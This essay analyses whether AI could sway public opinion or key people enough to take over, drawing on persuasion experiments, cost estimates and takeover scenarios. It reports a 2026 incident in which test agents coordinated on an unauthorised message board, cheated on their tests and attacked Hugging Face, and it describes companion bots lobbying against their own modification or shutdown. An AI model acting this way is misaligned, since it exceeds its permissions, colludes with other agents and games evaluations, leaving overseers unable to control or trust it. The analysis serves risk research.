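In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that most people who think about AI safety worry either that bad people will use AI to do harm or that a misaligned AI will take over on purpose. He found a third possibility scarier, in which AI models "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince them of something without any intention to do so. He estimated that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and thought the share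 might be 30% a year later.

Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade" and worries about this less than many of his friends in AI do. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

Cowen's experience is good evidence about open argument, where his students know he is trying to convince them and can argue back or stop listening. In Altman's scenario, nobody has to lose an argument. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal may have no opinion about it yet, and may not notice that the explanation favors one side. But this kind of influence is also limited, because the opinions that are easiest to change are often the ones people care least about and are least likely to act on.

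A small bias can matter more when it comes from one model than from many people. If a million human advisers each push their clients by about 2 points in a random direction, their biases almost cancel, and the average client moves by about 0.002 points. If all those clients instead use one model that is less biased than the advisers but pushes everyone by half a point in the same direction, the average client moves by half a point, 250 times as much.

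This only works if the bias pushes everyone in the same direction. Barnes describes another kind of unintended influence, in which models trained on what users like learn to tell people what they want to hear, and so confirm their existing beliefs. That would push a socialist and a libertarian further apart, and the average might not move. It could be very bad for public debate, but it isn't the shared drift Altman had in mind.

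Neither kind of drift is a takeover plan, because neither is aimed at control. A plan involves choosing whom to approach, changing tactics after a setback and turning support into something useful, such as a password or a data center, and a drift involves none of this. If researchers found that a chatbot had made its users unusually supportive of nuclear power, its developers could retrain it, and it would have no reason to resist. Altman's phrase "take over the world" is therefore an exaggeration, since people would still make the decisions, even if a machine had slightly influenced their opinions.

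But drift could make a later takeover easier. If it led people to trust AI more, they might hand over more authority to AI systems and object less when companies removed human checks. A misaligned AI that came later would then benefit without having persuaded anyone. In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, companies fight off regulation by having companion bots appeal to their users' sympathy, on the grounds that the new rules might lead to the bots being modified or shut down. The companies do this deliberately, but something similar could happen by accident if developers kept the models whose users were most upset at the thought of losing them.

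Drift might become difficult to reverse. To find out whether a model has changed people's opinions, researchers need to compare its users with people it hasn't influenced. If nearly everyone uses it, and its successors learn from what those users write, there will be few such people left. People who had come to like the change might also not want to reverse it.

### Would the instances act together?

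Deliberate mass persuasion by AI needs many instances to have the same aim. This is more likely for copies of a model than for a million strangers, because the copies start with the same dispositions. If each copy independently thought that humans should have less control over AI, each could try to persuade its own users of this without communicating with the others. But each instance also has its own instructions and user, and might care only about its own task. Two such copies would have the same kind of goal but not a common one, like two chess players who each want to win.

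An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems that were sometimes impossible. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

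Some of the agents put the group ahead of their own results. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. It tried to delay, but was then apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own test. So we can no longer safely assume that instances will stay separate just because their developers meant them to.

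This is much weaker evidence that instances would cooperate to persuade people. The agents were all trying to pass cybersecurity tests, so they already had a common interest in finding out how to cheat. Chatbots helping a million different users with homework, recipes and divorces have no such interest unless they share a hidden goal. The technical problem also suited teamwork, because once one agent found a trick, the others could use it immediately. Someone who persuades one voter learns something about persuasion but still has to persuade every other voter separately.

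The agents could also tell quickly whether an idea had worked, because an automated system scored their answers. AIs trying to make the public more trusting of AI over several years would not get such a clear signal. The agents also had a place to talk to each other, while instances in ordinary chats usually have no common message board, and many stop running when the conversation ends. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, which is plausible for agents with internet access but not for a chatbot that can only answer its user.

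Parallel conversations would keep some of their advantages even if the AI instances couldn't communicate with each other. The instances could still tailor their replies, never tire, cost little and push in the same direction. But they couldn't share what they had learned, or arrange for one minister to hear from several different voices. Their campaign would look more like Altman's drift, but with a motive behind it.

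A campaign also doesn't need every instance to join. The attack went ahead even though about 500 of the agents on the board took no part in it. If a million chatbots joined a campaign at the same rate, it would still have over 580,000 persuaders. The other 400,000 or so would matter mainly if some of them told people about the campaign.

Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's figures, was one of METR's investigators. According to Mother Jones, she later wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents had got that far by breaking into computers, and in the persuasion that Mother Jones describes, agents persuaded another agent.

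## What one AI conversation does, and how long it lasts

Both views depend on how persuasive an AI is in a single conversation, and researchers have tested this in experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total.

### AI against skilled humans

Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, led three of the largest studies. In the most demanding one, on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. Three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

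The human experts had a lot of help. Debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, had about an hour and a half of practice, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The professional fundraisers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

The AI was still much more persuasive than the humans. In the first two experiments, it moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The elite debaters' effect was 6 points smaller, or about 8. In the third experiment, the fundraisers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI beat them by 5.9. It also beat ordinary online workers and the winners of the persuasion tournament. Among people who later answered a follow-up survey, the human persuaders as a group had averaged 7.3 points, so the fundraisers' thousands of earlier conversations seem to have given them no advantage over the other humans.

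Human persuaders also differed little from one another. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting debaters again after coaching, and none exceeded the AI's average. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to separate skill from luck, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the real differences. It estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points among persuaders of the same kind. If debaters' true effects follow a bell curve centred on 8 points with that standard deviation, a one-in-a-thousand debater would reach about 10, still well short of the AI.

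This supports Alexander's argument that the best humans are nowhere near the limit of persuasive skill, since the AI was about eight standard deviations above the average debater. But those standard deviations are tiny. If a superb debater is only 2 points better than an average one, an AI could be much better than the superb debater and still not change people's views very much. Charisma may also make little difference when typing to a stranger about policy, since even Bill Clinton couldn't use his voice, face or fame.

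### How much of the advantage is speed

Before the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The debaters then trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment. In the second experiment, the researchers also limited one group of AI persuaders to human speed and message length.

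| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Delaying the AI's replies was easy, but models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. So the researchers set a new target each day:

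new target = (desired average − share of sample collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If the first 40% of the sample averaged 60 words, for example, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote about 1,750 words over six turns, while a coached debater wrote about 350. So part of what looks like persuasive skill is the amount the AI writes within a single conversation, which is separate from the number of conversations it can hold.

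Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they contain more factual claims. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7. We would expect the opposite pattern if the AI had been persuading people through charm. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, no clear difference remained between human and AI persuaders.

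The evidence that claims cause persuasion is weaker than the evidence that the two are related. Slowing the AI reduced its words, speed and claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. The relationship between claims and persuasion was very strong, but it comes from comparing only 13 groups of conversations.

The AI has a real advantage in text because nobody can type 294 words in a second, but the chat software probably made that advantage larger than it would be in some other settings. The software disabled copying and pasting, so humans couldn't use prepared answers, and it stopped them typing while they waited for a reply. Someone talking at an ordinary pace says over 200 words in the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54, and an AI couldn't talk much faster and still be understood. It might therefore lose much of its advantage in a meeting, though the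 experiments didn't test this.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Persuasive skill grew slowly as models got bigger. A model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much.

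Changes developers made to a model after its main training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The same method added less than a point to leading commercial models. A fairly skilled AI persuader may therefore be cheap to build, which would help anyone who wants to run many of them.

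Instructions mattered too. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories and appealing to people's moral values worked less well. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed.

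About 30% of the claims in these most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what made them persuasive, because one model told to make up its facts made more false claims without persuading people more. Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the expert study, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

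Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and measured the share who took the chatbot's side on a policy. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Across all the conversations in the second experiment, prominent sources and numbers were almost unrelated to how far people moved.

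That is evidence against the idea that claims are what persuade people, but it doesn't refute it, since a conversation can contain many claims without citing a source for any of them. People's views shifted most when the chatbot urged them to act, such as by calling a state representative. But the chatbot may have done this because they were already starting to agree, so the pattern doesn't show that calls to action persuade anyone.

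### Does it help to know the listener?

Giving an AI information about the person it is talking to seems to make it only slightly more persuasive, if at all. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The models saw people's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

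Salvi and colleagues seem to have found something very different. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), they had participants debate a human or an AI, and gave some of these opponents anonymised personal information about the participant. According to a summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the study had 900 participants, and GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had this information. Its odds of persuading someone were then 81.2% higher than those of a human without the information.

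These two figures appear to be the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is 1.81 to 1. GPT-4 had the personal information and the human did not, so the result combines the effect of the information with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Comparing the same model with and without the information is a better test, and in the much larger 2025 study it showed only a small gain.

This weakens the argument that an AI could persuade nearly everybody by playing the right character for each listener. If people needed very different persuaders, even a rough description of the listener should have helped a good deal. An argument that works on one person apparently tends to work on others too, at least on policy. But the AI had only nine facts and a short explanation to work from, far less than ten years of someone's email would reveal. The experiments are weak evidence about an AI adviser that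 knows a politician's debts, rivals and private doubts.

### Candidates and campaign adverts

People may be easier to persuade about a policy they have rarely thought about than about a politician they already love or hate. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested persuasion about politicians in experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

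In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. The chatbots moved them by a couple of points. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, a digest of a press report, one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump said they would after talking to a pro-Trump bot. The figure for Harris was one in 21. Some of them might have changed their answer anyway, since people don't answer survey questions with perfect consistency. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten switched.

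A key person is probably more like an American with a firm view of Trump than like someone with a vague opinion about a planning rule. So the small US effect may be a better guide to how well an AI would persuade such a person than the 14 points in the expert study. But the Canadian and Polish results show that even views about candidates can be fairly easy to change.

Rand's comparison with adverts relied on other studies, but Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and campaign videos in the same experiment. One issue was whether immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for lower, in-state fees at state colleges. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate its effect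 at 5.9 points.

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the video, but they took much more of people's time. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat had seven turns and over 600 words to read. On immigration, the video had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect. One chat might therefore do no better than two or three different adverts, which matters to anyone who has to compete for people's attention.

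### From opinions to actions

A takeover plan depends on people taking action, and a change of opinion is a poor predictor of whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations took about seven minutes.

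A conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second increase is about one extra signature for every five people the AI talked to.

The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions, but came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the strategies came first, at 23.7 points. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

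An AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could still be related. With only 15 points to compare, a measured correlation of 0.05 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second experiment is even less precise. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to explain. But these results do mean that we can't infer how much an AI changes people's behaviour from how much it changes their answers on an attitude scale.

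The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it gained signatures mostly among those who did. So it mostly got sympathetic people to act, and much less often turned opponents into activists. An AI with similar abilities would more easily get a small favour from an engineer who already likes it than recruit one who thinks it should be shut down.

The effect was weaker when the action took more effort. In the first experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a button up to 100 times. People who had talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

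Donations are the best evidence that AI can beat professionals at changing behaviour. In the expert study, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers. Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. It hardly matters to a charity whether extra money comes from larger gifts or more donors, but a plan that needs someone to open a door depends only on how many people agree.

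The researchers did not slow the AI down in the donation experiment, so its success there may or may not be due to how much it said. They told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the fundraisers on everything from emotional appeal to helping them form a plan. Participants may have given high ratings to whoever convinced them.

### How long the effect lasts

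In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey. Of those in the three attitude experiments, 2,782 rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

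The researchers registered a plan in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up, though they analysed both with the same statistical models. They also checked whether differences in who replied could explain the results, and the AI's lead in the attitude experiments remained.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If people kept losing 60% of what was left every month, an effect of 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. But 1.9 points remained, which suggests that most of the change is temporary but a small part lasts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

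How much this matters depends on what the AI needs people to do. If it needs someone to release a password, the effect has to last only until they do it. If it needs the public to still support it in a year, it must keep renewing the effect, as Barnes described. If each person had one conversation a month, each conversation added 12.9 points, and 40% of the total remained by the next, the effect would eventually alternate between 21.5 points just after a conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. But the follow-up didn't test repeated conversations.

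### Is this the skill that persuading a key person requires?

The highest rate of action in these experiments is far below the near-certain success that the key-person argument needs. The second petition experiment gained about one extra signature for every five people. If an AI had a one-in-five chance of persuading each of five key people, it would have only a 0.03% chance of winning over all of them. Signing a petition also takes just a minute and risks very little.

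Few of these paid volunteers had reason to distrust the person or machine they were talking to, and none would lose a job or go to prison for agreeing with it. A key person could end the conversation, ask a colleague or have an expert check the AI's claims. Many of those claims would also be about her own work, where she is harder to overwhelm with facts.

In other ways the experiments may understate what an AI could do. The AI had only a few minutes with each person, far less than a trusted adviser would have, and it couldn't offer or threaten anything. The newest models in the expert study were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have released more capable ones since. The average of 14 points may also include a few people whose minds the AI changed completely, although if a plan depends on one particular person, that person may not be one of them.

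A better test would give people a strong reason to refuse, such as having a large sum of their own money at stake, and count how many gave in. The AI-box games did something like this, but with humans playing the AI and only a handful of gatekeepers. Until someone runs such a test with an actual AI, the evidence neither supports nor rules out the claim that AI has the skill to win over key people.

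The evidence shows that AI is better than skilled humans at persuading strangers by text, largely because it can say much more. The argument from numbers requires less than that. Even when the AI was made to type slowly, it matched coached debaters, and a million instances would not need to have that limit.

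## The view that attention and resistance limit mass influence

AI instances can only persuade people who are willing to talk to them, and running more copies doesn't give people more time to talk. Suppose a billion people would each spend ten minutes a week discussing politics with an AI. About a million instances working around the clock could hold all of those conversations, so about 299 million of Karnofsky's 300 million copies would have no one to talk to.

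Sceptics about mass persuasion think attention is scarce. They also expect people to resist much of what they hear, return to their earlier views afterwards, and hear the opposite from others. If they are right, we can't work out an AI's total influence by multiplying the effect of one conversation in an experiment by the number of conversations the AI could hold.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

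The political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A voter must first receive a message, and only then can she accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this idea to AI. (The same team later ran the 2026 comparison of chatbots with campaign videos.) As a formula:

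chance of persuading someone = chance that they receive the message × chance that they accept it once received

An argument can't affect someone who never reads it, but most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, so they don't test whether an AI can get people's attention. Political campaigns, by contrast, spend heavily on adverts, phone calls and door-knocking to get voters' attention. AI companies' own tests have the same limitation as the experiments, and Chen and colleagues found a further problem with OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model. It relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought the model's messages were, which is rarely a good guide to how much a message changes people's minds.

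Even when the average chances of receiving and accepting a message have both been measured, multiplying them can overestimate its influence, because the people most likely to receive it may be the least likely to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive far more political messages, but they also have settled views and know the usual replies. Suppose one person in five is like this, with a 50% chance of receiving a message and a 2% chance of accepting it if they do. Everyone else has a 2% chance of receiving it and a 20% chance of accepting it. The average chances are 11.6% and 16.4%, and multiplying them gives an estimate that the message will persuade 1.9% of the population. It will actually persuade about 0.5%, because most of the people who would have accepted it never receive it.

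### What it costs to persuade one person

In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state tuition for immigrants living in the US illegally. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose students had excelled but couldn't afford college. Compared with an unrelated video, both the chatbot and the teacher's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

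The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It also covered two more subjects, the minimum wage and which restrooms transgender people may use. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

The researchers then estimated the cost of persuading people outside a survey. The basic calculation is:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

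For adverts, Chen and colleagues started from the effect that had lasted, which was 5 percentage points. But their participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, unlike YouTube viewers. So the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if people saw the video as a YouTube advert that they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which left an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person in every 2,000. At 5 cents per viewing, that comes to $100 per persuaded person.

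For chatbots, they measured what it cost to start a conversation. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta, which owns Facebook, and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents to run the model. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost to $2.64. It was $2.39 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The researchers assumed these conversations would have the full 5-point effect, so it would take 20 to persuade one person.

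| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than adverts almost entirely because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of adverts by 99% and did not cut the effect of chatbots. If they had instead kept 14% of the adverts' effect, the experts' median estimate, adverts would have cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbots. Even if adverts do cost $100 per persuaded person, chatbots are cheaper only if they keep at least half to three-quarters of their survey effect in the real world.

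A smaller discount for the chatbots' effect than for the adverts' is reasonable, because someone who types a reply is at least paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube advert to end may not be. But the transcripts suggested that the survey participants were more open to the chatbot than the people who came through Meta, and Chen and colleagues accept that they may have overstated its effect. These estimates also count a "persuaded voter" as one extra person who supports a policy a month later, and nobody measured how anyone voted.

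Finding enough people may be a bigger problem than the price. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. Even these numbers may be too high, because the adverts came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would gain 5,500 supporters.

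The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and, under the same 1% assumption, gain 21,000 supporters. This is fewer than the Meta chatbot would gain, which fits poorly with their conclusion that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale. At 14%, however, the adverts would gain about 290,000.

The paper has since come out in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with almost the same results. According to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), the journal version estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter and traditional methods cost $100. It also reports 5,150 people in the first experiment, while the preprint reports 5,198. The smaller number is probably right, because the preprint's total of 10,417 is correct only with that number.

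The finding that chatbots are only as persuasive as adverts is out of date. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found them about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign video on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage. If that advantage lasted and recruitment cost the same, a chatbot would now cost between $21 and $49 per person persuaded. A more persuasive model would still not reach the 99 in 100 people who scroll past the recruitment advert.

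### Why a large audience is hard to get

Tappin's argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* supports both the sceptics and people who think ordinary skill is enough. If he is right, an AI that already had a huge audience would not need exceptional skill to influence public opinion.

Running many instances doesn't give an AI a large audience. It could write a million posts in an afternoon that hardly anyone reads. The easiest way to get a hundred times the usual audience is to own a television channel or control what a platform recommends, and an AI doesn't gain either by writing more posts. Tappin's argument therefore implies that reach is what an AI most needs for mass influence and what its competitors will fight hardest to keep.

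Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez are more openly sceptical. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, they argue that AI will probably reinforce people's existing habits more than it transforms them, and that it will be hard to make large, lasting changes to public opinion. This seems plausible, since a shortage of political news isn't why most people who ignore it do so. Nyhan and his co-authors do expect AI to help groups that previously lacked the resources to produce propaganda or monitor people. That would let a small organisation catch up with a large one, which is still far short of having more influence than all the others.

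Recent elections give the sceptics some support. *Don't panic yet*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, finds that AI did not have the large effects on elections around the world that many people feared in 2024, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is decent evidence about what people did with the AI of 2024, but weaker evidence about today's models, and weaker still about an AI with its own aims and access to a popular platform.

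### How much people resist

When people do listen, they resist most on subjects where they already have firm views, such as the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris that moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, but those adverts moved people by only about one point. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, roughly a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, which would be about 1.3 points.

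Resistance seems much weaker on ordinary policy questions. In the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for elections than for most policies.

People might also learn to protect themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief education about AI helps. But only telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to be enough. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and this made no detectable difference. Hedrih suggests that people may see an AI as more neutral in a scientific study and might be more suspicious of one elsewhere.

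### Chatbots that already have an audience

Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Ethan Porter, who studies misinformation, expects it to be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments. But many people already talk to chatbots without being paid to. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Altman's figure for ChatGPT that October was a tenth of the world each week, which would be about 800 million people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some conversations with chatbots are about politics.

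Whether reach is scarce depends heavily on which systems the AI controls. An AI running inside one of these services would not need to buy attention, but one outside them would face the same costs as a political campaign.

Text messaging is an option between buying adverts and controlling a chatbot. US political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers use special platforms to hold conversations with voters by text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for conversations like these. A text message reaches the recipient's phone, though she can still ignore it.

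Even if a chatbot has a billion users, they mostly use it for things unrelated to whatever it might try to persuade them of. Someone who asks for a soup recipe would find it odd if the chatbot brought up tax policy. To influence her without seeming strange, the chatbot would have to slant its answers to the questions she does ask.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary chatbot use could shift people's political views. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports on a Yale study in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, produced in response to simple questions, influenced people's social and political opinions even though nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the shifts as subtle and reports that they could occur even when the summaries were factually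 accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite two studies on how ordinary chatbot conversations can shift political views, Potter and colleagues (2024) and Yousefi and Madsen (2026).

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that seemed neutral but framed choices around a particular value, such as fiscal conservatism. It concludes that subtle framing can affect people's preferences about the US budget without false claims or open partisanship. It also describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models moved people towards the model's side, even when this went against their own party, and recognising the bias did little to prevent this.

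This kind of influence makes both of Zaller's steps easier. The user asked the question, so she will probably read the answer. As in Altman's scenario, nobody seems to be arguing with her. But a slanted answer about immigration only reaches people who ask about immigration. The studies measure how such an answer affects the people who read it. They don't measure how many of those people would have asked the question.

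Despite their general scepticism, Nyhan and his co-authors think one of AI's greatest effects on politics could come from governments that control AI development and build their preferred narratives into it. Humans would choose the slant in that case, but a misaligned AI inside a popular chatbot would have the same audience.

### An estimate, with and without a rival

Suppose a popular chatbot discusses one policy, once, with 100 million of the roughly 260 million adults in the US, and argues for the same side each time. If its effect faded as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about ten months, the total influence would be:

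straight afterwards: 100 million × 12.9 = 1,290 million person-points

ten months later: 100 million × 1.9 = 190 million person-points

The table spreads these totals across all American adults. It also shows the result if the AI had to recruit people through Meta adverts, using Chen and colleagues' estimate of 1.1 million conversations.

| | Recruited through Meta adverts | Popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
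| Conversations | 1.1 million | 100 million |
| Average change across all adults, straight afterwards | 0.05 points | 5.0 points |
| Average change across all adults, ten months later | 0.008 points | 0.7 points |

The popular chatbot has about ninety times as much influence, with the same persuasive skill. Its figures are probably too high because they assume that an effect measured on paid volunteers in Britain would be just as large among ordinary users in America. The AI in the British study also argued as hard as it could for 14 minutes, which is very different from slanting an answer. However, an AI looking for helpers might care less about the average effect than about a few strongly affected users.

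Suppose a second AI discusses the policy with the same 100 million people and argues the other side. If it is equally persuasive and the two effects simply subtract, the average change is zero. If it reaches only half of them, the average change after ten months is about 0.4 points.

The rival might also be less persuasive. In the second experiment of their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people who agreed with it by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for Grok 4. If a model as persuasive as Grok answered one as persuasive as Claude every time, about 37% of the stronger model's effect would remain. The average change after ten months would then be about 0.3 points.

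Timing could matter more than any difference in skill. Suppose two equally persuasive AIs talk to the same people, one ten months before a referendum and the other the day before. On polling day, the first has an effect of 1.9 points and the second 12.9. To preserve its early effect, the first AI would have to talk to them again shortly before the vote.

It is still an assumption that one side's effect subtracts from the other's. Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue both for and against the same policies, but each participant heard only the side he or she disagreed with. Depending on the model, chatbots moved 17 to 26 percentage points of participants towards the more liberal position and only 8 to 12 towards the more conservative one. Since the two groups started with different views, we can't tell whether the liberal arguments were better or the people who heard them were easier to persuade.

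*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 made people less sure of their political views but did not make them more sure. If this holds more widely, two AIs arguing against each other could make everyone less certain without changing the average opinion. That could help an AI that only needs people not to object, though it would not help a political party that needs enthusiastic volunteers.

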